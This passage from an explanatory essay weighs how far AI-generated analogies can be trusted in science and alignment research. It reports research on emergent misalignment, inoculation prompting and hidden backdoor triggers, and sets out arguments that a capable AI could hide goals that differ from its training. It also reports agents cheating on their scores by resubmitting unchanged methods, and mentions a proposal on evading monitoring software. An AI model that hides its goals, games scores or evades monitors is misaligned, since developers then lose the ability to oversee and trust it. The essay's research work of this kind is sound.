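A program inspired by superconductors may outperform other programs for reasons unrelated to superconductors. Xu and colleagues added their method to SimpleTES, an existing automated research system. One of the best results was a superconductor-inspired program that detects anomalies in tables of data. It scored 0.679, compared with 0.629 for the best program from SimpleTES alone and 0.491 for Isolation Forest, a standard method.

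In an ordinary superconductor, electrons of two kinds pair up with opposite momenta, which cancel out. If the two kinds have different ranges of momentum, they no longer match exactly, but they may still pair up if each pair has some momentum left over. The strength of the pairing then rises and falls in a wave across the material.

In the anomaly detector, two scores that often disagree take the place of the two kinds of electron. One is high when any single measurement is extreme, and the other is high when the combination of measurements is unusual. The program pairs the scores using a wave that runs in the direction of their greatest disagreement. It then smooths the result over similar records and adds it to a combined score.

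The wave may be what makes this work. But the smoothing might do most of the work, or any method that took account of the disagreement might do as well. Researchers usually settle such questions with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much the result changes. Xu and colleagues ran one on the two stages of their own method, limiting the task description and screening the proposals, and found that both helped. They did so on two other tasks and left the borrowed mechanisms in place. To find out whether the physics matters, someone would have to compare the detector with versions like these:

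| Version of the detector | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the two scores | How much does the rest of the program add? |
| Average, smoothed over similar records | Is smoothing enough? |
| Constant pairing instead of a wave | Does the wave matter? |
| Wave in a random direction | Does it matter that the wave follows the disagreement? |
| Ordinary statistical combination with as many adjustable settings | Does the physics beat a generic method? |

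If the smoothed average scored 0.67, the borrowed physics would account for at most 0.009 of the final score, even though the program beats the best one from SimpleTES by 0.05. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to put as much effort into tuning each version as they put into the original. They should also use new data. The search generated up to 1,600 proposals and kept the one that did best on four datasets, so some of the program's lead may come from quirks of those datasets.

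An ablation could also test a prediction that follows from the analogy. In the superconductor, a greater mismatch between the electrons gives a shorter wave. If the detector works for the same reason, its best wavelength should get shorter as the two scores disagree more, and it should need no wave where they agree. If the best wavelength were unrelated to the disagreement, the program would have copied the formula without the reason behind it.

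Another program's analogy is better justified. Chemists use the "nudged elastic band" to find the easiest path from one arrangement of atoms to another, by adjusting a chain of intermediate states until no force pushes it sideways. The program applies this to genes by letting a gene's pattern of activity spread through the tissue like heat until it is even, and measuring the sideways force along the way. The force is zero for random noise, which already follows the easiest path, but a real spatial pattern bends the path. This gives a mathematical reason to expect a score based on this force to detect patterns. The program scored 0.918, against 0.906 for SimpleTES and 0.853 for the best existing method, though a simpler measure of the spreading might do equally well, which an ablation could test.

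Some analogies seem to contribute little to the ideas they accompany. In *LacMaterial*, Guo (2025) had OpenAI's o3 design solid electrolytes, the materials that carry lithium ions inside some new batteries. One analogy was with data centres, whose networks have spare routes in case a connection fails. The leading candidate was a well-known compound of lithium, lanthanum, zirconium and oxygen, with some of the lanthanum replaced by neodymium and some of the zirconium by hafnium. Each substitute is chemically very similar to the element it replaces, and databases already listed related compounds containing them. Nothing about spare routes suggests neodymium or hafnium. Asking o3 to mix elements at both sites without mentioning data centres would help test whether the analogy mattered. Guo checked the proposals only by computation, so it isn't known how well the new material would conduct lithium.

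The same doubt applies to the mouse brain study. The analogy was with communication networks, but PCMCI is a general statistical method developed largely for climate data. The original problem already described two signals whose own past behaviour hides their influence on each other, so a search for methods that handle this might well have found PCMCI without any analogy.

The full-description transplant request asks a model to borrow a mechanism but not to map any objects or relations. Its best proposals had a utility of 0.524, about the same as the 0.508 for the best proposals from explicit analogies. The mapping may help a person check a proposal, but in this comparison it had no visible effect on how well the best ones performed.

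### Ten analogies from two subjects

Having many proposals also helps less if most of them are alike. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), a separate group led by a different Shen, asked ten models for ten analogies to each of a large set of stories and sentences. They had GPT-4o-mini sort the answers by subject. Even when the prompt asked for creative and diverse answers, the ten analogies covered only about two subjects on average. Grok-4.5 did best, with 3.5. Given a sentence that began "Don't judge a person", a model would repeatedly use books and quiet rivers.

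Drawing analogies from many subjects rather than a few can greatly increase the chance of finding one that works. Suppose that each subject has a 10% chance of providing a working analogy, independently of the others. Ten analogies from ten different subjects would give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all ten came from two subjects, and those from the same subject succeeded or failed together, the chance would be only 19% (1 − 0.9²).

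Asking a second model for analogies doesn't always help, because it may give similar ones. The analogies from Grok-4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.72 on a scale where 1 means that two collections of text are indistinguishable. Some other pairs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, overlapped less, so choosing models whose analogies differ is more useful.

The researchers also tried several ways of making the open models' answers more varied, with mixed results. For Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini, the method that added the most variety lowered average quality from 4.28 to 3.80 out of 5. For Mistral-7B, one method raised the diversity score from 0.33 to 0.53 and lowered quality only from 4.32 to 4.21. GPT-4o-mini rated the quality. The analogies were for everyday sentences, so nobody could test whether any of them worked.

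The biomedical study found much the same thing with scientific problems. Its 150 proposals came from only seven or eight fields without an explicit mapping, and from about three and a half times as many with one. Having the model spell out relations before it searches may therefore produce more variety than telling it to be creative.

### Ratings before and after the work

Most laboratories can test only a few ideas, so they have to choose, and the obvious way is to ask experts which look best. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out an idea that somebody else had written, spending 103 hours on average. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew which ideas the system had written.

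Other experts had rated the ideas on a ten-point scale before anyone tried them. A new group of 58 reviewers rated the finished projects.

| Average rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

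Beforehand, the experts preferred the AI ideas to the human ones on every measure. Afterwards the AI ideas scored lower than the human ones on every measure, and their scores had fallen significantly more. It is less clear that the AI ideas ended up worse, because the final differences in excitement, effectiveness and overall rating are significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but no final difference is significant if each idea counts once. Counting each idea once is safer, because four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence.

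Experts' ratings of the ideas before anyone tried them hardly predicted the ratings afterwards, so the early ratings were little help in picking good ideas in advance. The correlations were mostly weak, and for AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, meaning that the ideas experts first found more exciting tended to be rated less exciting once someone had tried them.

The reviewers' comments help explain this. At the proposal stage, many of them assumed the method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. One called the outcome of an AI idea "pretty hard to predict" and said everything depended on the experiments. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and also noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs that the first group had mostly missed. In six of the AI projects, researchers had used an automatic evaluation in place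 of an expensive study with human raters, but leaving those projects out didn't change the conclusions.

The ideas in this study were new ways of prompting language models, and few if any were analogies between distant fields. Newer models may also produce better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But human experts gave the misleading ratings, and they were judging work in their own field. Someone assessing an analogy between seismology and brain research usually knows at most one of the two fields well.

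### Whether people should choose from a model's list

A common suggestion is that models should supply analogies and people should select them. Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, recommend this division of work after comparing GPT-4 with 199 business students. Everyone read two stories. One was the familiar story about destroying a tumour with converging rays. In the other, sailors praise dolphins for pushing them to shore, but the sailors whom dolphins pushed out to sea never came back to report it.

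Each participant then got one of two problems. In one, a factory needed supplies, but no single transport route could carry them all, which matches the converging rays. In the other, employees who finished a voluntary training course became more productive, but productivity fell when the company made everybody take it. This matches the dolphins, because people who found the course useless had dropped out of the trial. After participants made a first attempt, the researchers gave them a hint that they could use one of the stories, and recorded which stories they said they had used.

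Precision is the share of claimed analogies that were right, and recall is the share of right analogies that participants claimed.

| After the hint | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ray story | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, dolphin story | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Students, ray story | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Students, dolphin story | 0.75 | 0.39 |

GPT-4 never missed the right story because it claimed to have used both stories in 29 of 30 trials. Each story was right for half of the trials, so always naming both would give a precision of 0.5. GPT-4's reports showed almost no ability to tell which story was relevant. The hint may have led it to find a use for both stories, since it hadn't named either before the hint.

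GPT-4 was much better at solving the problems than at reporting which story it had used. After the hint, its answers fitted the right story in all 30 trials, while students' answers did so in 4 of 46 attempts at the factory problem and 17 of 46 at the training problem. So GPT-4 could solve a problem correctly and still name an unrelated story as its source. The source a model names is therefore weak evidence of how it arrived at an idea.

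The students were more selective, but this only weakly supports having people judge the analogies. Puranam and colleagues measured how often students were right about analogies they had decided to use themselves. They didn't ask students to pick the good analogies from a list produced by GPT-4. The students' precision of 0.67 is not far above the 0.5 expected from choosing stories at random, and the experts who rated research ideas did poorly at the task most like screening. The version of GPT-4 was from September 2024, so newer models may be more selective too.

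### Learning from earlier results

Models don't judge their own proposals well either. Xu and colleagues had each model screen the programs it had proposed by scoring them out of 100, ranking them in groups, or comparing them in pairs as in a chess tournament. None of these methods was good at keeping the best programs, and showing the model four similar programs with their test results didn't significantly help.

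A small model that had learned from past results did much better. The researchers trained it on 40,733 proposals whose scores they already knew. They took pairs consisting of one proposal *i* from the top 5% and one proposal *j* from the rest, and adjusted the model to reduce

log(1 + e^(−(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*)))

where *s* is the mark that the model gives. This quantity is small when the better proposal has a much higher mark. The training ignores the order of the weaker proposals, which doesn't matter if the aim is only to avoid throwing away good ones. A version that tried to predict every proposal's rank kept fewer of the best.

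On 5,783 new proposals, the screener could discard half and keep 82% of the top 5% by utility, compared with 50% if half were discarded at random. Given 1,000 proposals, a laboratory could run 500 tests and find 41 of the 50 best. About one test in twelve would find a top proposal, instead of one in twenty without screening. That is a worthwhile saving, but most tests would still fail.

The screener has two serious limitations. It learned from about 3,400 earlier results on each of 12 tasks, and the researchers tested it on those same tasks. If each result took a three-month laboratory experiment, collecting that many for one task, one at a time, would take about 850 years. The screener also reads the finished program, so somebody has to turn the analogy into working code first, and the screener can only save the work of running it. It may have learned which kinds of code do well on these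 tasks without learning anything about analogies.

Signals that take less effort to obtain are weaker. Guo chose among o3's battery materials by counting how often it proposed each one, and the chosen material appeared in four of ten rounds. This count favours the materials the model is most likely to generate, which has no obvious connection with how well a material conducts lithium. An idea's source field is slightly informative. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, proposals based on papers in biology or medicine were 1.25 times as likely as average to reach the top 1% for utility. Half of the tasks came from biology or neuroscience, so this may simply mean that sources close to the task's own field are safer.

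### The cost of testing

The average cost of finding one idea that works is

(cost of proposing an idea + cost of testing it) / hit rate

Testing an idea costs far more than generating one. In the biomedical study, generating explicit analogies cost about two cents per problem. Si and colleagues paid people $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus to carry out an idea, which came to about $2,660 for an average project, not counting computing and reviews. If one idea in ten works, each success costs about $26,600. Doubling the success rate would save $13,300 per success, while making the proposals free would save 20 cents.

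Scientists have more ideas than they can test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, delays move to physical experiments and checking results.

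The survey relies on scientists' accounts of their own work and doesn't separate hypotheses based on analogies from others. But more analogies would add to an already growing backlog. The respondents also reported a shift towards safer questions, which could leave the more unusual analogies untested the longest.

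## Relying on AI analogies in alignment research

Researchers with enough time and money can usually test an analogy about cells or batteries, but some analogies in alignment research can't be tested yet because the test would require a machine that nobody has built.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and to find out when they don't. Some of its questions can be tested on present models. For example, researchers can find out whether a training method makes a chatbot flatter its users less by training one and measuring the flattery. Other questions concern systems that don't exist yet, such as whether an AI far more capable than people would hide its goals from its developers. Baig, Joren and Benton point out in their August 2026 study *TASTE* that research on misalignment often involves forecasting the risks of future systems, with no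 established facts to check the forecasts against. Many ideas belong partly to both groups, because researchers test a method on present models in the hope that it will also work on later ones.

Two well-known analogies show how much this matters. One compares a training method to vaccination, and the other compares AI training to human evolution. People came up with both, but the same checks apply to an analogy from a language model.

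### A vaccine against bad training data

Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which can have odd side effects. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code have also expressed hostility to humanity in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a simple way to reduce such side effects. They first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers rewritten in Spanish and capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals for unrelated questions too. Next they trained on the same data but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. When they tested this model without the instruction, it answered in English and still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals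 instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary letters.

They then tried the method on three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, one showed a model exploiting flaws in how its work was scored, and one only expressed unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the examples greatly reduced the general misalignment for all three sets. The models still learned the narrow habit shown in their examples. The one trained on insecure code, for instance, still wrote insecure code.

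Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, asked for the unwanted behaviour during training in much the same way. For example, to discourage a model from writing programs that pass only the tests it has been shown, they changed the training instructions to request such programs. The method reduced the unwanted behaviour in four settings without much loss of the skills they wanted to teach.

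A related method works on the model's internal numbers. In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) averaged these numbers over answers that showed a trait, such as flattery, and over answers that didn't. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector for that trait. In preventative steering, they added the vector while fine-tuning the model on troublesome examples and removed it afterwards. The model picked up less of the trait and kept more of its general knowledge than when they subtracted the vector after fine-tuning. Anthropic described the method as "loosely analogous to giving the model a vaccine".

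### Why asking for a trait can prevent it

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so that training has less reason to change the model. The arithmetic of training shows how this could work. Let *z* measure how strongly a model leans towards Spanish rather than English in a given context, so that the probability of Spanish is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

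For a Spanish training answer, the usual training procedure tries to reduce −log *p*, and the strength of its push on *z* is

d(log *p*)/d*z* = 1 − *p*

Suppose the model normally uses Spanish 1% of the time, but does so 95% of the time when told to. The push towards Spanish is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards capitals stays about as strong as before.

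Preventative steering has a similar explanation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, the model doesn't need to shift in the added vector's direction to fit the examples, because the vector already provides that shift. In the simplest version, fitting the examples takes a shift of size *s* and the vector supplies *α* of it, so training has to supply only *s* − *α*. Only that part remains when the developers remove the vector. The model would therefore keep some of the trait if the vector were too small, and lean the other way if it were too large.

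Several results support the explanation. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo instruction, worded much like an effective one but with no mention of errors in the code, did nothing to prevent misalignment. They also taught a model that "You are Alice" means answering in capitals and "You are Bob" means answering in Spanish. An instruction that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned that association. The wording was the same both times, so the difference must have come from what the model had learned to associate with it.

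The explanation is incomplete. Telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" can still bring out its general misalignment, although that sentence wasn't in the training data and doesn't ask for anything malicious. Tan and colleagues call this mysterious.

### Where the vaccine comparison fails

The first step in testing a proposed mechanism is to write out the whole mapping.

| Vaccination | Inoculation prompting |
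|---|---|
| The body | The model |
| A harmful germ | Training examples that show the unwanted trait |
| The vaccine | An instruction that asks for the trait |
| People receive the vaccine before they meet the germ | The instruction accompanies the harmful examples |
| The immune system learns to recognise and attack the germ | No counterpart |
| Later exposure is less likely to cause illness | A suitable instruction can still bring the trait out |

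The most serious difference is that a model has no immune system. A vaccine works by changing the body, whereas inoculation prompting seems to work by making the model change less.

A developer who took the comparison literally might inoculate a model once and then fine-tune it on any data. Under the proposed mechanism, there is no reason to expect any protection, because the new examples would lack the instruction and be as surprising to the model as before. An experimenter could easily test this by fine-tuning an inoculated model again on the same examples without the instruction. The model would resist the trait if it had something like immunity, and acquire it if the proposed mechanism is right.

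On other questions, the comparison with vaccines gives no definite prediction. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that bring out the trait more strongly before training work better as inoculations. The comparison could equally have suggested this result, because a larger vaccine dose often produces a stronger immune response, or the opposite, because many vaccines contain a weakened germ. The arithmetic above predicts the result they found, since a stronger instruction raises *p* and leaves less to learn.

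The same is true of hidden triggers. Tan and colleagues taught a model to misbehave whenever it saw a special marker by training it on 6,000 examples of secure code and 6,000 of insecure code that contained the marker. Calling the model evil in the training instructions did little to prevent this. Saying that the model was evil only when the request contained an unusual token worked much better, even without naming the token. One could say that a vaccine has to match the strain, but that analogy would not have helped anyone word the instruction.

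So far, the mechanism predicts everything the analogy does, at least as well. The analogy gave the method a memorable name and may have encouraged someone to try it, but the reason to trust the method is that it worked in experiments.

Those experiments used current models. The mechanism gives some reason to expect similar results from later models, as long as developers train them similarly. But the experiment with Alice and Bob suggests that an instruction works only through what the model expects to come after it. A much more capable model might interpret the same instruction differently, so developers would have to repeat the tests.

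### The evolution comparison

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues used human evolution to illustrate a danger in AI training. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants. It produced humans, who make plans and pursue goals, but very few of them aim to have as many descendants as possible. They want things like food, sex and respect. For most of human history, pursuing these things tended to produce descendants anyway, but contraception now often lets people have them without having children.

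The argument about AI runs:

1. Training adjusts a system until it scores well on some objective.
2. A capable system may do this by planning towards a goal of its own.
3. Different goals can lead to equally good scores during training.
4. So the system's goal may differ from the training objective, and nobody may notice until its circumstances change.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the third step with an AI agent that learns to navigate mazes. It earns a reward for reaching a door, and all the doors in training are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same rewards, so the rewards alone don't determine which of them the agent learns. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

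The maze shows that the danger is possible, and that argument doesn't depend on evolution. The comparison with humans adds an actual case in which selection for one thing produced a general intelligence that wanted other things. But it is only one case, so it can't show how often this would happen.

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew a bolder conclusion from human history. He warned of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities would suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour would not.

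Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected to these arguments in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) and *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). One objection is that they compare AI training to the wrong process. Natural selection adjusts the genome, which sets up the brain's general layout, its ways of learning and what it finds rewarding, but people acquire their knowledge and values by learning. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, directly adjusts the numbers that store what the network has learned. Pope therefore considers learning within one lifetime a closer match to AI training.

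| AI training | Matched to evolution | Matched to one person's learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Natural selection | Learning in the brain |
| The network's adjustable numbers | The genome | The connections between brain cells |
| The training objective | Leaving descendants | The brain's reward signals |
| The trained network | Human beings | One adult |

Pope also denies that modern life shows what happens when a trained system meets a new situation. The brains of a prehistoric hunter and a modern office worker learned from different experiences, so the two people are more like two systems trained on different data than one trained system in two environments.

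Pope objects to the sharp left turn because he thinks AI lacks what caused the rapid growth in human abilities. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Human abilities grew so quickly because culture let each generation keep what earlier ones had learned. AI developers already train their systems on a large part of what people have written, so he sees no similar store of lost learning that AI could suddenly start using.

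The objection about matching is strong, but even if learning in one lifetime is the right comparison, a learner can end up valuing something other than the signal that trained it. People's values grow partly out of what their brains find rewarding, yet many people would refuse a drug that they knew would feel wonderful. The lifetime comparison does make the likely gap between a learner's values and its training signal look smaller, since most people come to care about at least some of what their upbringing rewarded.

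In 2023, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the objection about culture by arguing that AI could make a sudden jump by a different route than humans did. Pope himself had mentioned two possible routes: AI systems that help with AI research, and AI systems that look for new training data to gain abilities. Pope's objection therefore removes one reason to expect a jump but doesn't show that there won't be one.

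### What present experiments can settle

Experiments support part of Hubinger's argument. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still tended to run to the far right. They played skillfully but went to the wrong place, much like the agent that looks for red things. Emergent misalignment is further evidence that training a model on one thing can teach it something else.

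The inoculation experiments are more encouraging. When the training examples fitted two lessons equally well, responding in Spanish and writing in capital letters, the researchers could choose which one the model would generalise. Natural selection had no foresight and could not do anything similar. This difference is a reason not to treat human evolution as a forecast for AI, although nobody knows whether such methods will keep working as models become more capable.

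Other parts of the argument are still open. Experiments on game-playing agents can't show whether a much more capable system would plan towards a stable goal for months, or whether it would hide that goal during training. A system might behave well in tests because it has the goals its developers wanted, or because it has different goals and recognises the tests. Good behaviour fits both explanations, just as the heat pump sales fitted two explanations. Researchers can try to find out which explanation is right by intervening on the models they have, but they would then need a reason to think that the result applies to a more capable one.

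Experiments test the method directly, so nobody needs the vaccine analogy any more, but the evolution analogy is still part of the evidence for the most important claims about future AI. It is a good reason to look for hidden differences between a model's goals and its training objective, but a poor basis for estimating how likely those differences are.

### Agents that improve alignment by trial and error

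Language models now propose alignment ideas themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures that public tests already measure, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each would read earlier research, write up a method, use it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and share the score with the other agents.

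For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. With two tests, for example, a method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on one and 20% on the other would score √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. A method that left any test unimproved scored zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by working on only one test.

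The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with these methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test their ideas before submitting them, whereas the agents kept the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison.

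The agents' advantage may have come more from testing than from better ideas. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea were both basically to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, though the agents' version had some further refinements. In another experiment, agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

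The improvements may have made the models worse at following instructions. All ten of the chosen methods lowered the models' scores for this, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within its margin of error, but the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

None of this directly measures how well analogies work. Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' 1,601 methods by type, and none of the types is an analogy with another field, nor is either of the two full proposals they print. Most of the methods were variations on standard ways of training a model, and 98% of those for flattery used the same basic approach. The study shows that agents can use known techniques well when they get quick feedback.

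In one of its smaller experiments, which comes closer to the question, the researchers reran the agents on two failures, flattery and power seeking, and let them test only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. On the tests that guided the search, the surprising methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones. In the conversations meant to provoke these failures, the surprising method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the surprising method for flattery did worse than the ordinary one and barely improved on the untrained model. So an unusual idea can do well on the tests used to select it and still do little outside them.

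### Models as judges of safety proposals

Most alignment ideas take longer than half an hour to test, so someone has to choose which ones to test. Baig and colleagues measured how well models do this by comparing their choices with those of experienced safety researchers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts.

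Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Four of the ten participating safety researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. The final 92 pairs of proposals include only those that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence after the discussion.

The human figure of 77% applies to pairs selected for having an unusually clear winner. Before any discussion or selection, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. A model that did badly on the clear pairs would probably do no better on closer ones.

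Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence of skill. Random guessing would usually match the researchers' choices on 40% to 60% of 92 pairs. The pairs also draw on only 50 different proposals, so they provide less information than 92 independent pairs would. The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%. Newer models did not reliably do better than older ones. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 51%, while its older Haiku 4.5 scored 56%.

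Some of the models' errors arose because they often judged how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed to judge the quality of the research instead. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 was right 31% of the time when it could see the question and 47% when it couldn't. A model with this habit might also favour an analogy because it neatly answers the request, which isn't evidence that the analogy is sound.

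The human researchers and Fable 5 might both have done better with more time. A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the published schedule, and pointed out that Fable 5 had used little text to reason. Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but most of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested at different effort settings didn't benefit consistently from more effort.

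A deeper limitation is that the test measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal works. In the study by Si and colleagues, experts' ratings of research ideas hardly predicted the ratings of the finished projects. Baig and colleagues found that the most common reason their researchers disagreed, in 23% of cases, was that they had different expectations about questions a more careful reading of the proposal can't answer, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave.

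This evidence about analogies is also indirect, because none of the proposals that Baig and colleagues print draws an analogy with another field. A typical one is about whether an AI system could use details such as response times to get past the software that monitors it. The instructions for writing proposals included a warning against "arbitrary mashups of concepts", which may have discouraged analogies between distant fields.

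Baig and colleagues also picked the best two of 40 proposals by a language model and entered them in a real selection process without telling the selectors. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a model with human help can sometimes produce an average proposal.

### How far to rely on a model at each stage

Researchers can freely use models to generate ideas, because another suggestion takes almost no effort to produce and can do little harm if somebody checks it. Analogies may be especially useful for problems where the usual approaches have stalled. Agents left to themselves kept returning to the same few methods, while asking for analogies produced much more varied ideas in the experiments on other sciences. It would also be useful to ask for the mechanism behind each analogy and the most important disanalogy. The answers may be wrong,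 but they give a specialist something specific to check.

A model's opinion deserves very little weight at present when ranking research ideas. If a laboratory had to choose between a sound proposal and an unsound one, a judge that was right 60% of the time would improve its chances only slightly over tossing a coin, and no study has shown that models reach even 60% when the proposals are analogies. Screeners trained on earlier results do better, but they need thousands of results from similar tasks. Alignment researchers could collect that many for failures they can measure in half an hour, but they have no results from systems that don't exist.

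There is a good case that weak judgement matters less than this suggests when ideas can be tested quickly. Suppose that 2% of ideas work and nobody can tell which. A team that can run 150 half-hour tests has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰), while a team that can run only four three-month tests has an 8% chance. A judge who doubled the share of good ideas among those tested would raise the slower team's chance to 15%, but could add at most five percentage points to the faster team's.

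The results from Chen and colleagues support this. Their agents succeeded without guidance from experienced researchers, and they didn't need to find the best method. On a ten-point scale where lower is safer, a method from the middle of the successful ones reduced a model's tendency to obey hidden instructions from 8.7 to 2.5, and the best method reduced it to 2.1. For failures like these, trying many ideas may well be a better use of money than arguing about which to try.

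The case depends on having a test that is quick and measures the right thing. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on a single test for hidden instructions, the winning method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it achieved 2% and −12%, so it made the model worse on the second. More experiments would only have produced methods better suited to the wrong target. Some failures may also appear only after an AI system has been working for days, which would make it impossible to run 150 tests in a weekend.

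**Testing ideas.** Models can do much of the testing, and a result deserves as much trust as the test behind it, regardless of who had the idea. Chen and colleagues used sensible safeguards that other researchers could copy: they kept one test hidden from the agents, had another model read the agents' code, and looked for cheating afterwards. They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. When an idea comes from an analogy, researchers should also run an ablation that leaves out the borrowed part.

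**Extrapolating to future systems.** This is where an analogy from a model deserves the least trust, and quick experiments help only up to a point. If we ignore ideas that fail now but would work later, the probability that a method will work on a future system is

P(it works now) × P(it still works later, if it works now)

Suppose the second probability is 50%. Experiments that raised the first from 60% to 99% would raise the product from 30% to just under 50%, and more tests of the same kind on present models could not raise it above 50%.

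Evidence about the mechanism can raise the second probability, and so can repeated success on larger and more capable models. Chen and colleagues provided some evidence of this kind by having Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on their measure of alignment, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This shows that a model can help to align a somewhat stronger one when people already know which failures to look for. It doesn't show that the same approach would work across a much larger gap in capability, or on a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

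People who use analogies to argue about distant AI systems could still test those analogies on the next generation of models. Chen and colleagues suggest training a program to predict the failures of each generation from what researchers knew about the one before. Supporters and critics of the evolution comparison could do the same by hand, writing down before a new model appears how its behaviour will depart from what its training rewarded, and under which conditions. Accurate predictions over several generations would be a reason to give the comparison more weight, as long as people who had never heard of it couldn't have made the same predictions.
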